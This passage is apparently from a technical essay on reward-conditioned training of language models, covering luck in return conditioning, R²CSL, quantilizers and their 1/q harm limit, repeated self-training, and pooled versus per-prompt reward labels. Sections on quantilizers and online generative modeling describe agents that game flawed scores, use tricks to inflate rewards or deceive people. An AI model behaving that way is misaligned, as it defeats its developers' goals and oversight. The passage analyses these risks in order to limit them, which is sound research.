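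The result changes when each label covers a band of scores, and a stricter top label is more affected by luck. If the top token stands for any score of 0.7 or more, A always qualifies and B qualifies 30% of the time. The model then writes A in 77% of cases and averages about 0.61. But if the token stands for the best 15% of answers, it covers only B's lucky attempts, so the model always writes B and its average drops back to 0.3.

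Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, found the exact condition for avoiding this problem. With unlimited data, a return-conditioned policy reliably meets a target if, and only if, the target carries no extra information about what the environment will do next:

$$p(s_t\mid \text{history})=p(s_t\mid \text{history},z)$$

Here the history includes the agent's actions so far, and *z* is the target. Gambling breaks this condition because the gambles in high-return recordings have usually succeeded, so the policy learns from data in which gambling looks safe.

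In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, Paster and colleagues counted a game as won if the agent made a tile worth 128. The return-conditioned agent won 57% of its games at its best setting. Training it on all 5 million recorded frames worked no better than training it on 5% of them.

Their remedy, ESPER, sorts trajectories into groups so that knowing the group doesn't help predict the environment's next move. It then labels every trajectory with its group's average return. In the example above, averaging would label every B with 0.3, so requesting the highest available return, 0.7, would produce A. The resulting agent won 81% of its games, and its results came closer to the target as the data grew.

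Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, pointed out that ESPER doesn't account for randomness in rewards. Their method replaces the return with a learned code that describes the rest of the trajectory. Training removes information about rewards and next states from this code unless the history and the chosen action already provide it. A second model estimates the average return for each code, and the agent uses the code with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues proved that the estimate equals the return the agent actually earns if the data matches the environment and the models fit the data perfectly.

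They tested the method on a choice between two levers with the same structure as Brandfonbrener and colleagues' two-action example. With 1,000 recorded pulls, ordinary return conditioning split its choices evenly between the levers, while their method came close to the best possible average reward at every setting. In FrozenLake, a game in which the agent slips on ice at random, the Decision Transformer performed about as well as their method when the recorded play was good, but fell further behind as the recorded play got worse.

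### Combining parts of different attempts

An agent may have recordings that each show one part of a task done well, but none that shows the whole task done well. Stitching means combining the good parts. Dynamic programming can do this because it estimates the value of each state separately. Return conditioning generally can't, because its label describes a whole trajectory.

Suppose that in one recorded trajectory an agent earns a reward of 5, reaches a crossroads and then earns 1. In another, the agent starts elsewhere, reaches the same crossroads and then earns 6. The best plan from the first starting point would earn 11, but the highest recorded return from there is 6. If the user asks for 6, the agent earns 5, its target falls to 1, and at the crossroads it takes the turn that earns 1. If the user asks for 11, the request has no match in the data, and the result depends on how the network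 extrapolates.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested whether neural networks could get around this limit. In one dataset, some trajectories ran upwards from the starting area and others ran from the left side to the goal. An agent that saw only its current position switched from one kind to the other. The Decision Transformer, which also reads the history, failed completely because every recorded history that began in the starting area continued upwards. When the researchers added trajectories that led off to the right, the agent that saw only its position failed too.

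Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, proposed R²CSL, a method that drops the consistency condition. At each state, the agent requests the highest return that the recordings contain from that state onwards. At the crossroads above, it would request 6 instead of 1 and finish with 11.

Liu and colleagues proved that this does at least as well as any target that obeys the consistency condition. Their proof uses a result about deterministic environments, so the guarantee is certain only in those environments. R²CSL needs about as much data as ordinary return conditioning, and it still depends on the training data's coverage.

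This version can miss the best plan. Suppose a third trajectory starts from the same place as the first and earns 7 by another route. R²CSL then sets its target return to 7 at the start and never reaches the crossroads. Liu and colleagues' extended version first rewrites the recorded returns, replacing the return a trajectory earned from a state with the highest return any trajectory earned from that state. The first trajectory's return rises from 6 to 11, so the agent follows it to the crossroads. In a deterministic task of H steps, H − 1 rounds of rewriting are enough to find the best policy that uses only recorded actions.

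In practice, the gains from R²CSL vary. Over nine datasets of simulated movement, R²CSL with a simple network reached a combined score of 602, compared with 491 to 524 for ordinary return conditioning with three fixed targets. With a Decision Transformer, the score rose only from 673 to 688. In two medium-sized mazes, the simple version scored below 1, whereas a version with dynamic programming scored about 50 in one of them.

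Another maze test varied how many of the recorded trajectories reached the goal. When one in ten did, R²CSL worked with its target set at the 95th percentile of recorded returns but failed at the 85th. When one in a hundred did, the target had to be at the 99th percentile. To request the best return in the data, a method has to find it first, and this gets harder as good examples become rarer.

### From control tasks to text

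None of these experiments involved language models, so applying their results to text requires inference. A single answer is an unusually simple environment because the next state is always the old text plus the token the model chose. The whole answer can also count as one action, which makes H equal to 1 and reduces Brandfonbrener and colleagues' limit to ε(1/α + 2) for scores between 0 and 1. The only randomness left in ε comes from the grader.

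If the grader is a fixed program, it gives the same text the same score every time, so ε is zero and luck can't enter this way. Quark's toxicity experiment and Korbak and colleagues' pretraining experiments used fixed classifiers as graders, so the luck objection doesn't count against the main evidence for reward tokens.

A similar problem can arise when the model fits its data imperfectly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that poor data and approximation errors can act like randomness even in a deterministic environment. Return conditioning then tends to favour bold actions that once earned a high return but are hard to repeat. In text, a bold opening to a proof might appear in many top-scoring answers because failed attempts that began the same way received lower labels. A real model might copy the opening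 and then fail to finish the proof, whereas a perfect conditional model would also reproduce the rest.

Grading errors also make labels depend partly on luck. The closest test of this is Yang and colleagues' choice between two levers with random rewards. Suppose human raters judge each answer once and developers turn the ratings directly into labels. If 1% of the answers to some kind of prompt deserve the top label, and raters also give it by mistake to 1% of the others, about half of the examples with that label are mistakes. If half of the answers deserve it, only about 1% of the examples with that label are mistakes. The same raters can therefore produce a reliable label on easy prompts and an unreliable one on hard prompts.

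A reward model trained on many ratings should reduce this problem, because it tends to average out the raters' disagreements and gives each answer one fixed score. ESPER's averages serve much the same purpose. But if the reward model is consistently wrong about some kind of answer, averaging won't remove the error, and the language model will learn it from the labels.

The coverage condition applies to text almost unchanged, and it is the part of this case most directly relevant to prompt shift. The condition is harder to meet for long answers. If an answer needs 20 correct steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, about one answer in a million is fully correct.

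The offline theorems assume a fixed dataset, whereas Quark's repeated rounds make good answers to the training prompts more common. These rounds don't directly help with kinds of prompts that appear only after deployment, because the model never trains on them.

The stitching objection applies differently to text. Two trajectories through a maze can pass through the same spot, but two different answers can't reach the same state, because the state includes everything written so far. With no shared states and one score at the end, R²CSL simply conditions on the highest score recorded for that prompt. This is still useful for reward tokens, because it means choosing the target to suit the prompt instead of always using the highest label. To combine a good opening from one answer with a good ending from another, a language model has to recognise that different passages serve the same purpose,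 and none of these theorems covers that ability.

Conversations and tool use bring back the original problem in full, because the model doesn't control what a user replies or a search engine returns. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the tasks with this kind of randomness. For example, an assistant that receives an ambiguous request might always earn four stars if it asks what the user means. If it guesses, it earns five stars when right and one star when wrong, and 30% of its guesses are right. Every five-star conversation in the data contains a lucky guess, so a model conditioned on five stars learns to guess, and it averages 2.2 stars.

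Prompt shift adds a further difficulty because new users may react differently as well as ask different things. If the assistant guessed correctly 90% of the time with the users in the training data, guessing averaged 4.6 stars and was the better choice. With new users whose requests it guesses correctly only 30% of the time, guessing averages 2.2 stars. Labels based on averages don't solve this, because the averages come from the old users. Yang and colleagues' guarantee also fails, because it assumes that the environment responds as it did in the data.

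## The case that conditioning on success is cautious but weak

Russo accepts that conditioning on success doesn't generally find the best policy, but argues that it makes a conservative improvement. If the success label matches the goal, exact conditioning never lowers the success rate. When it improves the rate very little, that is because it leaves the model almost unchanged.

His example is a choice between two levers that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. An agent that pulls each lever equally often succeeds half the time. After conditioning on success, it pulls the better lever 50.5% of the time, which raises its success rate to 50.005%. Always pulling the better lever would give 50.5%, so conditioning achieves 1% of the possible improvement. If reward tokens behaved like this on unfamiliar prompts, asking for a high reward would sometimes be useless but seldom harmful.

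### How much one round gains

Suppose the base model writes answer *y* with probability p(y), and the answer succeeds with probability s(y). Let *m* be the average success rate and *v* the variance, which measures how much the success rates differ between answers. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on success multiplies each p(y) by s(y)/m. The new success rate is

$$\sum_y p(y)\,\frac{s(y)}{m}\,s(y)=\frac{m^2+v}{m}=m+\frac{v}{m}$$

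because the average of the squared success rates equals m² + v.

If a model chooses between two equally likely answers with success rates of 0.1 and 0.3, the mean success rate m is 0.2, the variance v is 0.01, and conditioning on success raises the rate from 0.2 to 0.25. On a new prompt, the rates might be 0.19 and 0.21. The mean is still 0.2, but v is 0.0001, so conditioning raises the rate to just 0.2005. The conditioning is still exact, but the answers' success rates are too close together for the label to help much.

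The relative gain is v/m², which is 25% for the first prompt and 0.25% for the second. Russo calls this quantity action-influence because it measures how much the model's random choice of action affects its chance of success. If each token a language model writes is treated as an action, action-influence has a value at every point in the answer. Russo proves that conditioning raises the chance of success from each point by at least that proportion.

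He also identifies the optimisation problem that conditioning solves. PPO and related methods look for the largest improvement that keeps the new policy within a certain distance of the old one. Conditioning on success does the same with its own measure of distance, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. For a single choice of answer, the new policy π solves

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_y \pi(y)\,s(y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_y p(y)\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}-1\Big)^2\le\frac{v}{m^2}$$

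The left side of the constraint is the χ² divergence, and the right side is action-influence. In the first example, the answers' probabilities move from 0.5 each to 0.25 and 0.75, a divergence of 0.25. For sequences of actions, Russo's version sums both sides over the states that successful trajectories visit and maximises a first-order approximation of the improvement.

The χ² divergence rises sharply when the new policy favours rare actions. A limit of 1 lets an action with a probability of one in a million rise to about 0.1%, whereas the same limit on the KL divergence from the new policy to the old would let it rise to nearly 10%. Dropping a common action raises the χ² divergence less, so conditioning can eliminate answers the base model often wrote. Quark's KL penalty, which runs from the old model to the new, discourages that.

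However, the χ² limit equals v/m², which can be very large when success is rare. If one answer in a million succeeds, and it succeeds every time, the limit is about a million and conditioning moves all the probability to that answer.

This exception covers many reward tokens. With a fixed scorer, s(y) is either 0 or 1, so v is m(1 − m) and the formula gives a success rate of 1. An ideal model would get the requested label every time, however rarely the base model did. The gain in success is weak only if the outcome is partly random, as when it depends on a human rater or a user's reaction, or if the formula describes a single step of a longer answer.

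Because the relative gain equals the χ² divergence, developers could use one to predict the other. They would only need to compare the two models' next-token probabilities on successful answers they have already labelled, without generating or scoring new ones. This method helps less with new kinds of prompts, for which they have no labelled answers. A large divergence may also come from errors in the trained network instead of a real gain. Russo leaves open how well the measure works in large-scale training.

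### Labels that differ from the goal

Developers can make conditioning stronger by choosing a sharper label. Suppose the two answers to the new prompt always score 0.19 and 0.21. A label that matches the goal exactly marks each answer as a success with a probability equal to its score, so conditioning on success raises the average from 0.20 to 0.2005, as before. A label for every score above 0.20 selects the second answer each time, so conditioning on it raises the average to 0.21, which is twenty times the gain. Quark's quantiles are sharp labels of this kind.

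Russo calls such a label a proxy and compares its gain with that of the exact label:

$$\frac{\text{gain with proxy}}{\text{gain with exact label}}=\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{\tilde I}{I}}$$

Here $\tilde I$ and I are the action-influence under the proxy label and the exact label, and ρ is the correlation between how good the actions really are and how often they earn the proxy label. In the example, $\tilde I$ is 1, I is 0.0025 and ρ is 1, which gives the factor of 20. If the scorer ranked the two answers in the wrong order on the new prompt, ρ would be −1 and the average would fall to 0.19. The guarantee that conditioning does no harm therefore depends on the label still matching the goal.

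Russo illustrates the trade-off with 100 levers. Ninety-nine have an average reward of 0.5, but their individual rewards are often close to 0 or 1. The last reliably gives a reward of about 0.9. Over a range of moderate to high thresholds, conditioning on a reward above the threshold works much better than using the exact label. At still higher thresholds, it favours lucky results and makes the average reward worse than before, which Russo regards as a mismatch between label and goal.

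### Quantilizers and the limit on harm

A different guarantee covers harm that the scorer fails to notice. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed "quantilizers" as a safer alternative to systems that choose whatever action scores highest. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, and picks at random from the top few per cent by score. A strange action with an inflated score remains unlikely because it was rare in the base distribution.

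Conditioning on a reward token can also produce a quantilizer. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* calls sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model a natural way to build one. If the top reward label covers the best fraction *q* of answers to a prompt, an ideal reward-conditioned model samples from that fraction in proportion to the base model's probabilities.

The limit on harm follows from Bayes' rule:

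$$\frac{p(y\mid x,k)}{p(y\mid x)}=\frac{p(k\mid x,y)}{p(k\mid x)}\le\frac{1}{q}$$

The numerator on the right is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and the denominator is *q*, the share of base answers to this prompt that earn the label. No answer can become more than 1/q times as likely. If each answer does some amount of harm h(y) that is never negative, then

$$\sum_y p(y\mid x,k)\,h(y)\le\frac{1}{q}\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,h(y)$$

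so expected harm also grows by a factor of at most 1/q. The scorer doesn't have to detect the harm for this to hold.

Quark ranks the answers to all prompts together, so a label that covers 20% of the training answers may cover only 1% of the answers to an unfamiliar prompt. The table shows how this affects the guarantee.

| Share of base answers that earn the label | Largest possible increase | Limit if 1 in 10,000 base answers is harmful | Limit if 2% of base answers are harmful |
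|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times | 1 in 2,000 | 10% |
| 1% | 100 times | 1 in 100 | None |

These are worst cases, in which every harmful answer earns the label. If harmful answers earn it only as often as harmless ones, conditioning on the label doesn't change their share. But the bottom right cell is worrying for prompt shift, because an unfamiliar prompt can make both good answers rarer and harmful ones more common. Once the base model's rate of harm reaches *q*, the guarantee no longer limits the share of answers that are harmful.

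The same limit applies to good answers. If the base model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, conditioning on a label that covers 1% of its answers can raise that rate to at most one in ten thousand. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a quantilizer more powerful than its base model is also more dangerous. A commenter replied that an unsafe base distribution is the worse problem. For a reward token, that means the base model's behaviour on the new prompt matters as much as the label.

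Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy has a better guarantee of this kind. If a strategy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base model, that action might carry all the hidden harm. The guarantee assumes a limit on how much hidden good an action can do. Without that limit, rare benefits could cancel rare harms in the base model's average, and conditioning might keep only the harms. Carey shows that in this case only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee.

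Carey also trained quantilizers on recordings of people playing three simple games, each with a flawed score. In one, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to move forward without falling, but the score rewarded leaning forward, so a reinforcement-learning agent learned to lean until it fell over. Across the three games, the quantilizers did better on the true goal than the reinforcement-learning agents. They beat plain imitation only in the robot game, and the gain was substantial only when they copied the top 1% of the recordings. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, one of which was a pinball game where the guarantee applied in theory. Carey points out that a trained network only approximates a quantilizer.

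### Repeated rounds

If one round of conditioning is weak, developers can train on the new model's successes and condition again. Brun and Sun give a formula for a single choice with fixed success rates. After *k* rounds, the probability of an answer is proportional to

$$p(y)\,s(y)^k$$

If two answers have success rates of 0.1 and 0.3, the average success rate rises from 0.20 to 0.25, 0.28 and 0.293 over three rounds. If the rates are 0.19 and 0.21, ten rounds raise the average only from 0.20 to about 0.205, and the better answer needs about 46 rounds to reach 99% probability. They prove that the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision required, but becomes very large when the two best answers are almost equally good.

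Repeated rounds of conditioning also make the method less cautious. The limits from successive rounds multiply, so after three rounds in which a fifth of the answers earn the label, an answer can become up to 125 times as likely, the same limit as for a single round at q = 0.8%. With enough rounds, the model always chooses the best-scoring answer the base model could write, which a quantilizer is designed to avoid. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) reaches a similar result for generative models that train repeatedly on selected samples of their own output: their expected reward rises to the maximum and its variance vanishes. If attackers influence the selection, the reward may instead oscillate or settle away from the maximum, according to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025).

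The forum post *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* describes the danger for agents that first learn from human examples and then train on their own attempts. People in the human examples rarely break vases, deceive anyone or use tricks to inflate the score, so an agent that imitates them rarely does either. But as the agent's own attempts fill the training data, these behaviours could become common in the data and be paired with high rewards.

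The post's author expected the change to be gradual enough for people to intervene. Suppose an agent remembers 10,000 attempts, aims for the top 5% by reward, and by chance finds a trick that earns an enormous score. That attempt is one of the 500 best, so a model that imitates them should use the trick about 0.2% of the time. A commenter objected that a model that has learned how its environment works could change its whole strategy after one extreme reward. The author replied that the training program sets the target from the stored attempts, and that the model learns to imitate past attempts rather than to pursue reward.

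Under exact conditioning, the author is right about the first round, but the trick spreads quickly after that. If the agent refills its memory between rounds and the trick always scores in the top 5%, the trick's share of the agent's attempts grows from 0.2% to 4% and then to 80%. The post suggests keeping perhaps half of the training data from the original human examples, but the share would still grow from 0.2% to 2%, then 20%, then 100%. Stopping the growth would require keeping at least 95% of the data original, which would hold back good new strategies just as much.

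Long conversations raise a similar problem within a single round of training. If a model conditions each of ten replies separately on a label that applies to a fifth of replies, a particular sequence of ten can become nearly ten million times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

### From the ideal to a trained network

All these guarantees apply to the ideal conditional distribution. A network may not compute that distribution on prompts unlike those it was trained on, in which case the gain formula and the 1/q limit may not hold.

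Russo has one result for imperfect networks. Let Δ be the network's excess prediction error on successful answers, compared with the ideal policy. For text generation, the two success rates differ by at most

$$\sqrt{\Delta/2}$$

So if the excess error for a whole answer is 0.02, the network's success rate is within 10 percentage points of the ideal. But like Brandfonbrener and colleagues' limit, this limit weakens for prompts that were rare in training and doesn't apply to prompts that never appeared in it.

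The limit on harm is even more fragile. Suppose the base model writes a dangerous answer once in a million attempts, and the label applies to 20% of its answers. Ideal conditioning can raise that rate to at most five in a million. A network that writes the dangerous answer 1% of the time, and otherwise follows the ideal policy, has an excess error of about 0.01. Developers could easily miss an error that small, although it makes the answer ten thousand times as likely as in the base model.

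*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* acknowledges that unfamiliar inputs might lead a generative model to produce unfamiliar behaviour. As weak evidence against this, it mentions that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, tended to continue nonsense prompts with normal-looking text, and that the image generator DALL-E 2 drew normal-looking pictures when given gibberish. Neither system had a reward token in its input, so these examples don't show whether a request for high reward would change the base model's behaviour on strange prompts in the way Bayes' rule requires.

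## Does the label describe the answer or the prompt?

Even a network that followed Bayes' rule exactly on every prompt would reproduce whatever the label meant in training. In Quark, the label gives an answer's pooled quantile, which is its rank among the answers to all training prompts. A label could instead give the per-prompt quantile, which is the answer's rank among possible answers to the same prompt. The two quantiles differ whenever answers to some prompts score higher than answers to others.

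In an extreme case, half of the training prompts are easy, with answers that score between 0.5 and 1, and the other half are hard, with answers that score between 0 and 0.5. With two labels, the pool splits at 0.5, so every answer to an easy prompt gets the top token and every answer to a hard prompt gets the bottom one. On an easy prompt, the top token doesn't distinguish better answers from worse ones, so conditioning on it leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged. The model never trains on a hard prompt with the top token, so its behaviour in that case depends on how the network extrapolates. Training also does little to teach the network what the token means, because the prompt alone predicts it.

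In the training data, reward would still average 0.75 under the top token and 0.25 under the bottom one, but all of that difference would come from the prompts. Developers would discover this only by running both tokens on the same prompts, as Lu and colleagues did on their validation set.

Scores on real easy and hard prompts overlap more than this. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 on easy prompts and from 0 to 0.8 on hard ones, and both kinds are equally common. The pool again splits at 0.5, but the top token now covers the best 62.5% of answers to easy prompts and the best 37.5% of answers to hard ones. If 90% of deployment prompts are hard, it covers 40% of the base model's answers (0.9 × 37.5% + 0.1 × 62.5%), down from half in training. The token still means "a score of at least 0.5", but it no longer means "the better half of answers".

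Using more labels widens the gap between the two kinds of prompt:

| Number of labels | Lowest score that earns the top token | Share of easy answers that earn it | Share of hard answers that earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 0.74 | 32.5% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 0.84 | 20% | None |

With ten labels, no answer to a hard prompt carries the top token, so the overlapping case has the same problem as the extreme one. With five labels, the limit on hidden harm for hard prompts is about 13 times the base rate instead of 5 times. When Lu and colleagues used more quantiles, the text was less toxic but the language was slightly worse. They explain that a finer division raises the average reward in the best quantile. It also leaves the model with fewer examples of that quantile on prompts that seldom get a high score.

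### A constant that preference training leaves free

In these examples, the scores at least measured the same thing on every prompt. A reward model trained on preferences may not provide that. Developers usually train one with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

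The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same number c(x) to both leaves it unchanged, where c(x) can be any number that depends only on the prompt. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that training supervises only these differences. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) prove in *Poolwise* that adding c(x) also leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged, along with the accuracy figures developers usually use to compare reward models.

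Suppose the two answers to prompt A score 1 and 0, and the two answers to prompt B score 3 and 2. In each pair, the model gives the better answer a 73% chance of being preferred. Both answers to B are in the top half of the pool. Adding 5 to the scores for A makes them 6 and 5. The model fits the preference data exactly as well as before, but now the answers to A get the top token and the answers to B get the bottom one.

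Most uses of a reward model tolerate this. Choosing the best of several answers to one prompt involves no other prompt. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an ideal solution in which each answer's probability is proportional to

$$p(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where β is the weight of the penalty. A constant for the prompt multiplies all these terms by the same factor, which disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. Sorting answers to different prompts together is unusual because it relies on the part of the score that preference training leaves free.

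Training doesn't set these constants at random, so their effect has to be measured. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, the share was 34% to 64% for six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For human ratings of the same answers, it was about zero. Three of the six models had learned from ratings rather than preference pairs, so the Bradley–Terry constant can't be the only cause. Scores may also group by prompt because answers to the same prompt share a subject and a style. Much of the grouping remained when they replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction.

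The prompt can still change the score of an identical answer. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test in which a reward model scored the same response under two versions of a prompt that differed only in the race or gender they mentioned. The model gave systematically higher scores under the white and male versions. If developers ranked such scores together to assign reward tokens, the same text could get a higher token for one user than for another.

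The same score threshold can also keep a very different share of answers on another dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose a threshold that kept the top 30% of answers on half of the prompts in HelpSteer, an earlier dataset. It kept 26% to 35% on the other half. On HelpSteer2, it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. A label meaning "top 30%" would then have meant roughly "top half", a bigger change than in the example with 90% hard prompts. But the answers in the two datasets also came from different sources, so the prompts may not account for the whole change.

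### Making scores comparable across prompts

One remedy is to train the reward model on information that fixes the constant. If people rate each answer on a scale and the model learns to predict the rating, a shift in all the scores for one prompt increases the error. For a group of answers to one prompt, the squared error splits into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{error within the prompt}+(\bar r-\bar h)^2$$

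Here $\bar r$ is the average score and $\bar h$ the average human rating. Preference training has nothing corresponding to the last term.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested what this term contributes. They trained three otherwise identical versions of a reward model, one with the correct average rating for each prompt, one with another prompt's average, and one without the term. Each version selected its top 30% of answers from a pool covering 1,123 new prompts. For models of 1.7 billion parameters, people had rated the answers selected with correct averages 0.118 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those selected without the term. The version without the term was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%). In a separate experiment with pairs from HelpSteer2, the version with correct averages beat a Bradley–Terry model by 0.180 points.

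Picking the best 30% of a pool of answers is the same operation as giving those answers the top token, so this training should make pooled labels more accurate. The training requires ratings that are comparable across prompts, which are harder to obtain than a choice between two answers.

Another way to determine the constant is to have people compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory never required both answers to have the same prompt. It also argues that using different prompts can improve the annotations, because two randomly chosen answers then tend to differ more in quality, which makes the better one easier to identify. But it is hard to decide what such a comparison means when, for example, a rater has to say whether a good limerick is better than a mediocre explanation of a tax rule.

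### Ranking answers within each prompt

Developers can instead keep the scores as they are and rank each answer only against other answers to its prompt. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, call this rank the calibrated reward. It is the probability that an answer scores higher than a random answer from the base model, with ties counting as half:

$$C(x,y)=\Pr_{z\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,z)<r(x,y)\big]+\tfrac12\Pr_{z\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,z)=r(x,y)\big]$$

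The prompt's constant appears on both sides of each comparison, so it has no effect. If no two answers tie, the base model's calibrated rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 on every prompt. A label for the top fifth then covers a fifth of the base model's answers whether the prompt is easy or hard, and the model trains with the top token on both. This matters for real reward models because the relationship between score and rank can differ between prompts, as it did when Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 answers to each of ten prompts about helpfulness.

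The main cost is sampling. With K answers per prompt, the estimated ranks are all within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2K}}$$

of the true ones with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For K = 100 and a probability of 95%, this is about 14 percentage points. It is a worst case over all answers at once, and a single answer near the 80th percentile would typically be off by about 4 points. Balashankar and colleagues used 100 samples per prompt, which took about 29% of their total training time. Their training was equivalent to 80 passes through the data, so the share would be larger in a shorter run. For Quark's 85,000 toxicity prompts, 100 samples each would mean 8.5 million answers, compared with 85,000 in its first round.

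Labels can work with much rougher estimates of rank. Suppose an answer gets the top token if it beats four other answers from the base model. An answer whose true rank is *u*, between 0 and 1, does this with probability u⁴. The label covers exactly a fifth of the base model's answers on every prompt, and by Bayes' rule the labeled answers have an average rank of 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect label for the top fifth would give 0.90. Five samples per prompt therefore give most of the improvement in average rank that a perfect label would, and the labeled answers have the same distribution as the best of five sampled answers.

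In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) used between 1 and 20 samples per prompt in a related method, and found that a few can be enough. Their algorithm, QRPO, ranks each training answer by the share of the base model's sampled answers that score no higher. It then adjusts the language model so that the change in an answer's probability matches this rank. Because the ranks are spread evenly on every prompt, the algorithm can exactly calculate a normalising term that would be very hard to estimate from raw scores.

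More samples steadily improved the result when the training answers came from the base model itself. With answers from a stronger model, one to three samples were nearly as good as many, because most of those answers scored above almost everything the base model wrote. But if nearly every training answer ranks at the top for its prompt, nearly all of them get the same reward token, and the model has little contrast from which to learn what the token means.

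Reinforcement learning often uses a simpler adjustment. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and usually divides by their standard deviation. Subtraction removes any constant the prompt adds to all its rewards, but division can exaggerate trivial differences. For example, rewards of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 become the same three numbers as rewards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Labels based on ranks have the same flaw. Calibrating against the base model keeps the standard fixed, but GRPO's group comes from the current model, so its standard rises as the model improves, much as Quark's pooled threshold does.

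Sometimes only a rank within the prompt will do. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, train models for use with best-of-N sampling, in which the user draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. They weight each training answer by

$$N\,(P_{<y})^{N-1}$$

where $P_{<y}$ is the probability that the model's answer to that prompt would score lower. In the overlapping example, an answer that scores 0.6 beats 75% of answers to a hard prompt but only 50% of answers to an easy one. For N = 4, its weight should be about 1.7 on the hard prompt and 0.5 on the easy one. Its pooled rank of 62.5% would give a weight of about 1.0 on both, which is wrong for each.

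### What the comparisons show

No published experiment appears to have trained the same language model with pooled tokens and with per-prompt tokens. In their main tests of Quark's design, Lu and colleagues varied the number of quantiles, the KL penalty and how often the model wrote new answers, but kept the pooled sort. The available evidence comes from data selection and reinforcement learning.

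In the closest comparison, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six reward models to score 1,512 answers to 378 HelpSteer prompts. They selected the top 30% by raw score, then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt. Subtraction leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but it lowered the average human rating of the selected answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Answers selected by raw score had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for answers chosen at random. When the researchers tuned how much of the prompt's average to subtract for each model, the best amount was nearly always zero. The differences in average score between prompts therefore contained information about answer quality, even though training on preferences doesn't require them to.

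This result favours pooled scores for choosing data, but it applies poorly to reward tokens. Subtraction didn't change the ranking of answers within a prompt, so it did worse only because it selected answers from a different mix of prompts. Raw scores did better by taking more answers from prompts whose answers were good overall. A reward-conditioned model can't choose its prompts, so it gains nothing from a label that partly reflects how easy the question was.

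The overlapping example with two labels shows what happens at deployment if the model follows Bayes' rule exactly:

| Deployment prompts | Average reward, base model | With pooled top token | With per-prompt top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% easy | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Half easy, half hard | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% hard | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The per-prompt token adds 0.20 on every prompt. The pooled token adds 0.15 on easy prompts and 0.25 on hard ones, where it is more selective. Pooled labels therefore add more when deployment prompts are mostly hard, provided the network has learned the token on hard prompts. It has fewer examples to learn from, since only 37.5% of the answers to hard prompts carry the pooled token, compared with half for the per-prompt one.

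Balashankar and colleagues trained language models by PPO on raw and on calibrated rewards. At the same distance from the base model, calibrated rewards gave better results on helpfulness and harmlessness, and they matched the best existing methods on summarisation. The study measured how often the trained model's answer beat the base model's answer to the same prompt, which is very close to what the calibrated reward measures. But on helpfulness, the calibrated method's answers also received higher raw rewards from a separate judge. The calibrated method and GRPO performed about equally on the standard measure in a controlled comparison using 100 samples per prompt. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change the ideal result of reinforcement learning, so the gain over raw rewards must come from something else, such as the way calibration evens out the spread of scores.

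In most of its tests, QRPO matched or beat three methods that learn from pairs of answers. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it passed 32.7% of test cases on programming problems, compared with 30.2% for the best of the other three. None of those three used pooled ranks, so the results are evidence that per-prompt ranks are a usable training signal, but not that they are better than pooled ranks.

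### When a fixed standard is what people want

A per-prompt label only shows how good an answer is compared with other answers to the same prompt. Suppose 10% of the base model's continuations of a hostile prompt are free of insults. Half of the top fifth for that prompt then contains insults, and a model that follows the top label perfectly will write insults half the time. On a polite prompt where every continuation is harmless, the bottom fifth is harmless too, so the model learns to associate the worst token with harmless text.

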